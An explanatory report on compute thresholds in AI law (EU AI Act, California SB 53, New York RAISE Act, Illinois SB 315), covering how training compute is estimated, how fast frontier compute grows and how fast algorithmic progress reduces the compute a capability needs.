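# Horizon scanning and incident reporting for AI regulation when compute trends change

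## How compute thresholds work and why regulators need other signals

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws on advanced AI that classify models by the amount of computation, or "compute", used to train them. A developer whose model passes a set amount, called a compute threshold, takes on extra duties, such as telling an authority about the model, assessing its dangers and reporting serious failures.

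A compute threshold stays fixed until lawmakers change it, but the technology keeps changing. Developers change how much computation they buy, how they use it and how much capability they get from it. A regulator who works with a threshold therefore also has to notice when a model below it has become as worrying as the models lawmakers had in mind when they set it. A capability shift is a change in what AI systems can do that is large enough to alter the risks behind a rule, and it may not be detectable from a compute figure alone.

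### What the number counts

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with chip speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled and chip speed to how fast the car goes. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach the EU's main threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

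For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model that training sets), and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments the model learns from). The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

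For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, the calculation is 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is just above the EU threshold and about an eighth of California's threshold of 10^26.

A regulator can check the result using details of the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a second formula, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For instance, 10,000 of Nvidia's later H100 chips, each running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, would complete the example's training run in about 28 days.

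Neither method is exact. The European Commission accepts any estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. If the reported figure is 1.2 × 10^25, the true value could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25, so the example model could be above or below the threshold. The short formula also assumes a "dense" model, one that uses all its parameters on every token. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters. For these models, P should count only the parameters used for each token.

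Deciding which training to count is harder than doing the multiplication. Training usually starts with pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Developers then refine the model, for example through reasoning training, which mostly uses reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for good results) to teach it to work through problems in steps. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because later training used little compute when they wrote, usually around 1% of the pre-training figure and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. The EU and Illinois also count later training, which can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. A model with 75 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP after pre-training, below the EU threshold. Adding 14% brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25, above it.

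The EU total excludes some computation that contributes to a model's abilities. The most important case is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Under the guidelines, a provider counts the computation used to generate those outputs, unless the data is public, but not the computation used to train the stronger model. A distilled model can therefore gain much of the ability of a model far above the threshold while its own total stays well below it. The thresholds also exclude inference compute, the computation a model uses each time it answers or acts after training.

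### The thresholds in law

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy in October 2023 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Pistillo and colleagues describe as the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states have since adopted the same number. In the EU, the 10^25 threshold comes from Article 51 of the EU AI Act, and the 10^23 threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines. The table shows the position in December 2026. It draws on the guidelines, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which compares the three state laws.

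| Law | Training compute above | Status | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Applies since August 2025 | The provider documents the model, adopts a copyright policy and publishes a summary of the training content. |
| EU AI Act, Article 51, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Applies since August 2025 | The provider notifies the Commission, evaluates the model, reduces its systemic risks, secures it and reports serious incidents. |
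| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | The developer publishes a report with each new model and reports critical safety incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework. |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | In force from January 2027 | The duties resemble California's, with a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | In force from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 | The duties resemble California's, with faster incident reports and a yearly independent audit of large developers. |

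In the three states, "large" means more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Neither EU threshold alone determines how a model is regulated. The lower one is a rule of thumb for models that generate language, or that make images or video from text. A model that passes it but can only transcribe speech still falls outside the law. The upper one creates a presumption that the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A provider may try to rebut that presumption with evidence that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the upper threshold if its capabilities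 or impact match those of the leading models. The American laws don't allow this, so they don't cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, whatever it can do.

The EU has also been able to enforce its rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July, but they did not roll back anything already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

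### Why lawmakers chose compute

Timing is probably the strongest reason to use compute thresholds. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but a company about to train one for months has already planned how much compute it will use. The EU relies on this by requiring providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 floating-point operations, which may be before training starts.

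Compute is also easy to calculate. It reflects both the size of the model and the quantity of data, so lawmakers can set one threshold where they might otherwise have needed two. The measure is fairly hard to game, since a developer who uses less compute with the same methods will get a weaker model.

Outsiders can check how much compute a model used, at least in principle. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many ran and for how long, and can confirm this without seeing how the model works. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that, in practice, the most demanding EU duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify compute claims for itself.

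Compute thresholds also keep small developers out of scope, because compute costs money. A university group will not pass 10^25 FLOP by accident. How well this works depends on where the threshold is set. In July 2025, at least 201 models had already passed the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 may have, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI reported in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

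Tests of a model's capabilities and the number of people who use it are more direct measures of danger than compute. Heim and Koessler accept this but still prefer compute as a first filter, because the better measures arrive late and cost more to obtain. In their scheme, the threshold identifies which models deserve closer examination, and the results of that examination determine what the developer must do. The case for compute is much stronger in this modest role than it would be if the threshold alone determined which safeguards a model needs.

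Not everyone accepts even this modest role for compute thresholds. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) warns that rules tied to a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date, and that giving a regulator the power to update them may not solve the problem. It proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, much as American law does with banks and insurers. The regulator would then not have to decide which models the rules cover, but someone would still have to find out what the companies' models can do and what smaller companies and freely downloadable models have made possible.

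### The two assumptions underneath

A compute threshold works if more compute means more capability, and if the most advanced developers keep using more of it.

The first assumption has good evidence behind it. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used in pre-training and how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and better prediction tends to bring wider abilities. But these relationships hold for a given set of methods, and methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency (how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability) improved tenfold, a developer could match the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model of the earlier example with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the new model would fall outside the presumption. Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* likewise concludes from mixture-of-experts and other compute-efficient designs that models trained with fewer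 FLOP can pose similar risks.

Refinement after pre-training further loosens the link between training compute and capability. Studies that Heim and Koessler cite estimate that such improvements can be equivalent to up to 5 to 20 times more training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 1 to 4 × 10^25. This weakens their case for counting only pre-training compute. Refinement adds little to the compute total, as they argue, but it may add a lot to capability, which the total is meant to indicate.

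The second assumption is that training compute will keep growing quickly. Training compute for leading models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, or tenfold every 20 months. While that continues, a regulator can see each new generation of models coming because it needs a far larger training run than the last. If growth slows and progress comes from better methods or from more compute when models are used, the next jump in capability could come from a model trained with about as much compute as last year's models.

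These changes can make a fixed threshold either too low or too high. The EU's presumption is meant to identify models that match or exceed "the most advanced", and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time. As compute grows, a fixed threshold of 10^25 becomes too low because it covers models that are no longer close to the most advanced. The American laws target a fixed scale of harm: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. As methods improve, building a model capable of that harm takes less compute, so a fixed threshold of 10^26 becomes too high. A regulator who knows only that a threshold is out of date cannot tell whether to raise or lower it.

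### Looking ahead and looking back

Two other kinds of information can help. Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of developments that may matter to policy. For AI, this means tracking developers' compute use, new training methods in research, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Open-weight models matter because other people can keep improving them after release and the original developer cannot take them back. Scanning can give months of warning, but it will also produce false alarms, because most promising research results change little outside the laboratory.

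Incident reporting covers events that have already happened. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set for it, though each law has its own definition of the incidents that developers must report. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Reports come late, and they depend on someone noticing the event and being willing to report it. Their main advantage is that they do not depend on a theory of where capability comes from. A report that a model did something nobody thought it could do is equally informative whether the cause was a larger training run, a better method or more computation while answering.

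The EU has started to use both horizon scanning and incident reporting. On 16 November 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, presented a review of technological developments to the AI Act's advisory forum. According to Uuk, it covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where the EU was affected and what they changed afterwards. The Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts use such evidence to send the Commission a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose systemic risk. The Commission can then designate the model as having systemic risk, even if its training compute was far below 10^25 floating-point operations.

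## Checking whether training compute is still growing as fast

A regulator can test the claim that growth in training compute has slowed, and late 2026 is a good time to do so because the published data, mostly from Epoch AI, conflict. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (those among the five largest by training compute when released) has grown 5× a year since 2020. The same page reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. Growth in the computing power sold has therefore slowed a lot, while the trend in training compute looks unchanged.

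### Projecting from the largest known run

One simple check is to take a known training run, project it forward at both rates and see whether anything that large has appeared. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI (now part of SpaceX) released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Seventeen months later, in December 2026, the largest run should be:

- at 5× a year, 5 × 10^26 × 5^(17/12) ≈ 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP
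- at 2.5× a year, 5 × 10^26 × 2.5^(17/12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP

No public estimate comes close to either projection. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch's database, reported on 2 December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10^26. OpenAI released that model in September, when the two projections were already 3.3 × 10^27 and 1.5 × 10^27. The record had less than doubled in fourteen months, growing about 1.7× a year.

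Much of this apparent sharp slowdown comes from starting the comparison with Grok 4, which was unusually large for its date. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who thinks xAI spent heavily on compute to make up for weaker methods. The comparison could instead start with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Epoch AI puts Claude 3 Opus, which it considers similar to GPT-4 in training compute, at 1.6 × 10^25, and labels the figure low-precision. If that figure is used for GPT-4, training compute grew by a factor of about 59 in the three and a half years to GPT-6 Astra, or 3.2× a year. That is still below 5× a year, but the slowdown is much milder.

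### What a long average hides

Either version would barely change an average taken since 2020. If compute grew 5× a year for five years and only 2× in the sixth, the six-year average would still be about 4.3× a year. Epoch's 90% interval for its 5× trend runs from 4× to 6×, so the headline figure could still look correct after a year in which growth more than halved.

The growth rate has changed before. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute behind the leading models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, while researchers looking back over the decade in 2022 found a doubling time of about six months, according to the background to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew by up to 9× a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but that growth among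 the largest language models slowed to about 5× a year around mid-2020, once they had caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds.

The chip figures have the same problem. Epoch AI reports that the world's total stock of AI computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022, but that figure doesn't show that growth in quarterly sales dropped from 6× to 2.5×. A regulator should therefore fit a second trend to roughly the last eighteen months and put it next to the long one. The short trend will be noisy because it will include only a handful of models, but it can shift noticeably when growth changes.

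### No larger run, or no larger run known

The bigger difficulty is missing data. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The seven largest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch's capabilities index in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The database can't show whether Anthropic has trained a larger model than GPT-6 Astra.

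The RAND question is whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Its rules for settling the answer show how much outsiders depend on disclosure. The organisers will accept a statement from the developer or, if there is none, wait for an estimate by Epoch.

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch records the developer's figure for training compute when one is available and otherwise estimates it from details such as the hardware and how long it ran. When those details are missing too, Epoch has sometimes inferred compute from benchmark scores, as it did for Claude 3 Opus. A regulator should leave these inferred figures out when checking whether compute still predicts capability. If a developer found a better method, its model would score higher, and the inferred compute would rise even if the real compute had not.

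When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, the training run may have been small. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and in many cases considerably less. A reply in the same thread notes that the statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Even so, some of the year's leading models apparently fall outside the frontier-model definitions in California, New York and Illinois. The reply also mentions a pre-training run that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. Until a postponed run happens, it can't be distinguished in the data from a slowdown in compute growth.

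Hardware estimates can partly make up for undisclosed training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing capacity equal to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. An H100 running at half its peak speed for 100 days completes about 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP. At that rate, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra would need about 220,000 H100s, or an eighth of that capacity, and a run of 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP would need about 1.15 million, or two thirds. OpenAI could not have spared two thirds in 2025, when half of its compute went to serving users. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that the company's capacity would roughly quadruple again during 2026, so the larger run would need only about a sixth of it. By the end of 2026, OpenAI probably has the hardware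 for a run on the 5× trend, but outsiders can't tell whether it has used the hardware that way.

### Why growth might slow

Epoch AI has broken down the growth in training compute since 2018 into faster chips (about 1.4× a year), more chips per run (1.7×) and longer runs (1.5×). The main arguments for a slowdown are about how long developers can keep adding chips and extending runs.

Adding chips takes longer as the numbers grow. In an essay using figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI set out what a developer has to arrange at each level of spending, and how long it takes:

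| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

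Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion all at once, because they don't know what it will earn. They fund one stage and wait to see the returns before deciding on the next, so longer lead times delay every later decision as well. Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. On the trend at the time, a trillion-dollar cluster would have arrived around 2030; with the delays, it would arrive around 2035. Epoch's essay is inconsistent about the size of the effect. Its main argument uses a year, but Epoch writes in the closing caveat that lead times might rise by four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months".

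Since then, the spending figures have gone against the prediction, at least in the short run. The essay assumed OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2× a year. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×. However, the essay applied its argument to a company's whole stock of compute. It said training runs could keep growing at 5× a year if developers gave training a larger share, but only for another year or two, a period that is ending about now.

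The limit on run length comes from what a developer gives up by starting early. Suppose a company wants to release a model on a certain date. A run lasting T years gets T years of computing from each chip, but it has to start T years before the release, with the hardware and methods of that time. If hardware and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to

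T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI takes methods to improve 3× a year and computing per dollar 1.35× a year. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This agrees with Epoch's central estimate, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Frontier training runs have grown about 1.4× longer each year since 2020. At that rate they will reach the ceiling around May 2027, but the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may have reached it already. Once runs stop lengthening, compute growth of 5× a year falls to 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6×. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a different method. It calculates how much compute each model would have received if its hardware had trained it for exactly one year, and finds growth of 3.2× a year instead of 4.8×.

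Under the formula, if methods improved 6× a year instead of 3×, the best run length would fall to under six months. Developers would then have a reason to use less training compute just as each unit of it produced more capability. A regulator watching only compute might mistake this for a slowdown in AI progress.

### How developers can keep growing

Developers can build data centres faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. Epoch AI now puts the construction time for a gigawatt-scale site, which can draw as much power as a large city, at about two years, near the short end of the range in the table. The record for the largest single site has also grown by 3.3× a year since August 2024, according to Epoch.

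Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. This allows larger runs than one site could support, though Transformer describes it as less efficient than training in one place.

The third way is for a company to take a larger share of the world's chips, or to use a larger share of its own for training. Epoch's study of the leading laboratories estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Quadrupling it each year would then require the world's spending on AI hardware and data centres to more than double annually, from perhaps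 $1 trillion in 2027.

The arguments that growth in training compute will slow are probably right, but their timing was too early. Companies still have a few years before they reach the limits on growth. For a regulator planning one or two years ahead, a return to rapid growth is as plausible as a plateau.

### Where the compute goes instead

When pre-training runs stop growing, developers still use their chips for other work. Each GPT model before GPT-5 had used roughly a hundred times the compute of its predecessor. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its pre-training would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, but it used less compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that a 10^27 run would have taken at least 200,000 chips, and probably many more, out of the roughly 500,000 that OpenAI had at the start of 2025. Using that many for months would have left too few for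 serving users and testing new ideas. Reasoning training offered similar gains for far less compute. Josh You expected no pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which includes training after pre-training, is consistent with that.

The shift has changed how much a given amount of compute improves a model. In an essay written jointly with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. The extra training likely used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. Epoch AI thinks using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

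Suppose two developers each use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model. One uses all of it for pre-training, while the other uses 1.0 × 10^26 for pre-training and the rest for reasoning training. Both models fall on the same side of any compute threshold, but the second could be far better at solving problems. When the EU wrote its threshold, pre-training made up 90–99% of total training compute, so the mix hardly mattered. By the time of the essay, reasoning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months. That rate could not last long, because a single tenfold increase would raise reasoning compute from a tenth of pre-training compute to the same amount. But it lasted long enough to change what total compute indicates about a model's capabilities.

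The usual count of training compute leaves out the separate "reward models" that developers train to grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. It also leaves out compute used after release, when a model can do more if it has longer to think or has tools such as a web browser and a place to run code. Epoch's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6× in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×. So inference can expand much faster than the number of chips.

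*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) defines the "pretraining frontier" as the level of capability that developers can reach by scaling up pre-training alone, given the data, chips and energy available. While that frontier keeps advancing, regulators can follow a few rich companies and roughly predict each new model from its inputs. If it stalls, more companies reach it and compete by trying different ways to get past it. Caputo thinks the EU is more vulnerable to a stall than its law suggests. The Commission can designate any sufficiently capable model, but it can't evaluate them all, so in practice it relies on the compute threshold to choose which models to examine. He recommends that regulators also monitor data, inference compute and new algorithms.

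He wrote in January 2025, when several laboratories were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. Pre-training has since stalled less than he feared, but his argument about the law doesn't depend on a complete stall. Epoch's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Progress sped up when this new kind of training arrived, while the largest known runs were still growing.

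### How many models will pass 10^26

A regulator also needs to know how many models a fixed threshold will cover. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 a year later and over 200 by 2030. Epoch first estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip performance per dollar and run length. It then assumed that other models' compute would be distributed below that maximum as it has been since 2010, and counted the models above the threshold.

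The result depends on growth, but less than one might expect:

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: compute grows 4.6× a year | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

Even if investment levels off, the number of models above the threshold grows about sixfold in three years, because other developers keep reaching the level of compute that the leaders have already passed. Growth in the largest training runs matters much more for a higher threshold. The first model above 10^28 FLOP appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median one and 2029 in the conservative one.

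The projection leaves out better methods, apart from a warning that they will make models at any given level of compute more capable. It therefore doesn't account for developers who could cross 10^26 but find they don't need to, as Anthropic apparently did with most of its 2026 models. It also counts a base model and its later refinements as one model, where a law might count several. The European Commission is in a good position to check the forecast, since every provider of a model above 10^25 has to notify it. Around 30 models above 10^26 in January 2027 would fit the median scenario. Around 10 would suggest that investment has levelled off, or that developers are getting what they want from smaller runs.

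### What a regulator can measure

Notifications from developers are the most direct source of data on training compute. The leading models passed the 10^25 FLOP threshold in 2023, so learning that another model has passed it adds little. To follow the trend, a regulator needs each model's total compute, with pre-training and reasoning training listed separately. Notifications don't cover models below the threshold, and totals that follow the legal definition leave out any compute it excludes.

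Chip sales give the earliest warning, because a company has to obtain chips before it can train on them. But sales figures are hard to convert into estimates of computing power. Nvidia, the largest seller, doesn't consistently break down its sales by type of chip, as Epoch AI notes, so analysts have to infer the mix from its revenue and comments to investors. Chips may also sit unused for a quarter or two after they are sold. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Some chips also disappear from the records. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

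Short dips in sales can also mislead. Epoch AI sees some sign that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Sales figures also don't show how buyers will use the chips.

Data centres are difficult to hide, and Epoch estimates their capacity from satellite images, building permits and company statements, often before they open. It expects its figures for the largest sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time. The sites in its database held only about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. Epoch has looked hardest for the biggest sites and concentrates on the United States. A large site does not necessarily host a large training run, because its owner may divide it among customers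 or use it for inference. A developer may also link several smaller sites into one cluster. President Biden's executive order had a separate trigger for computing clusters, at 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The largest site today, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has fifteen times that capacity.

Cloud companies' rental records could fill part of the gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. But Google, Meta and SpaceX own large fleets of chips, and a run on a company's own chips leaves no rental record. Developers who rent tend to use several suppliers. Anthropic gets chips from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX, so no single supplier can see all of its computing. Even a complete set of bills would give only chip-hours, and a regulator would still have to ask Anthropic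 how many went into training.

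## Estimating how fast better methods reduce the compute needed

The amount of compute that a given capability requires keeps falling, so a regulator has to follow it alongside the amount that developers use. Researchers usually call this fall algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better training data. They express it as g, the factor by which the required compute shrinks in a year:

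C(t) = C0 / g^t

Here C0 is the training compute of the first model to reach the capability, and C(t) is what a developer needs t years later. To find how long the requirement takes to fall to some lower level C, rearrange the formula:

t = ln(C0 / C) / ln(g)

Suppose a model first reaches a worrying capability with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the three American states. The table shows how soon another developer could match it with less than 10^25 FLOP, and so fall outside the EU's presumption. The last column shows how soon the training would need only about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which a single H100 chip could do in a year at half its peak speed.

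| Yearly gain g | Required compute halves every | Falls below 10^25 FLOP after | One H100 could do it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 8 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1 year | 3.8 years |
| 60 | 2 months | 7 months | 2.1 years |

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) reports that published estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from 3× to 60× a year. He thinks regulation based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. At the low end of the range, lawmakers have about two years to respond before the compute needed for the capability falls below the EU threshold. At the high end, it falls below the threshold before most parliaments could amend a law.

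### The historical baseline

To estimate g, researchers need each model's training compute, capability and release date. Missing compute figures make this difficult, and capability is hard to track over many years because models soon get nearly full marks on any one test.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided this difficulty by measuring how well models predict text in two standard collections. They extended a standard scaling law so that each parameter and piece of data could count for more every year, then fitted it to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A halving time of h months corresponds to g = 2^(12/h), so the central estimate is about 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×.

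People usually round this to 3×, and it still influences policy documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2× to 6× a year and attributes that range to a 2024 study, probably this one. But the study's estimate covers only pre-training, and only up to 2023, before the first reasoning models. It also can't show how much less compute a model needs to write software or solve scientific problems, because better text prediction doesn't translate into those skills at a fixed rate.

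The interval understates the uncertainty. The fitted model treats all developers in a given year as equally efficient, an assumption that one of the study's authors now calls clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He reports an argument by another researcher, Parker Whitfill, that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% interval widens to 1.5× to 64× a year.

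### Newer models and broader tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to compare models that never took the same test. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on which a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same result on an easy one. They then related each model's capability score to its training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

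The slope k measures how much extra compute raises the capability score, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation differ in size but share methods and data. The estimates averaged 0.168. Using this value, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

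A small error in k changes the estimate a lot because k is part of an exponent. The estimated gain is about 4× a year based on Llama 2 alone and about 20× based on Llama 3.1. The full range is 1× (no progress) to 50×. The researchers also had too little data to test whether the gain differs between small and large training runs.

As a check, they compared models directly by finding the first model in a narrow band of capability scores, then looking for later models that reached the same band with less compute. Across ten bands, the median gain was about 10× a year, but individual results ranged from 2× to 400×, and they call the method "quite unreliable". A trend line may rest on only three models, and chance timing of releases can badly distort it. For instance, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Treating that as a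 monthly trend would give a yearly gain of 5^12, or about 240 million×.

The highest estimate in Barnett's range comes from a similar comparison by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch's compute figures with an index that averages ten tests, for models from 2023 to 2025. At each score level, the author drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope was 16× a year. The average slope, weighted by the author's judgement, was 57×, rounded to 60× in the title.

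That average depends heavily on one score level, where the slope was almost 30,000× a year. Leaving it out and keeping the other weights cuts the average to about 25×. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter blamed the result on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models that had used a lot of compute for what they could do. The author removed both and still got 44×, with the median unchanged at 16×. The commenter accepted this but objected that developers may have tuned newer models to the tests, and that reasoning models spend more compute on each answer, so their lower training compute overstates the saving. The author guessed 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

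Epoch AI surveyed these studies, and its best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, counting all training compute. A simpler comparison in the same essay suggests a smaller gain of 2× to 5× a year. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge.

### Why the gain depends on scale

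The visible changes in model design seem too small to explain a gain of 10× a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet Epoch AI points out that their designs are fairly similar. Better data could explain part of the gain, since developers now filter their training text carefully and add large amounts of machine-written material aimed at the tasks they care about.

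Scale could explain another part. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran their own experiments instead of comparing existing models. They first changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error (a method called ablation). Most individual improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes made a modern Transformer 7.9× as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, so the improvements overlap.

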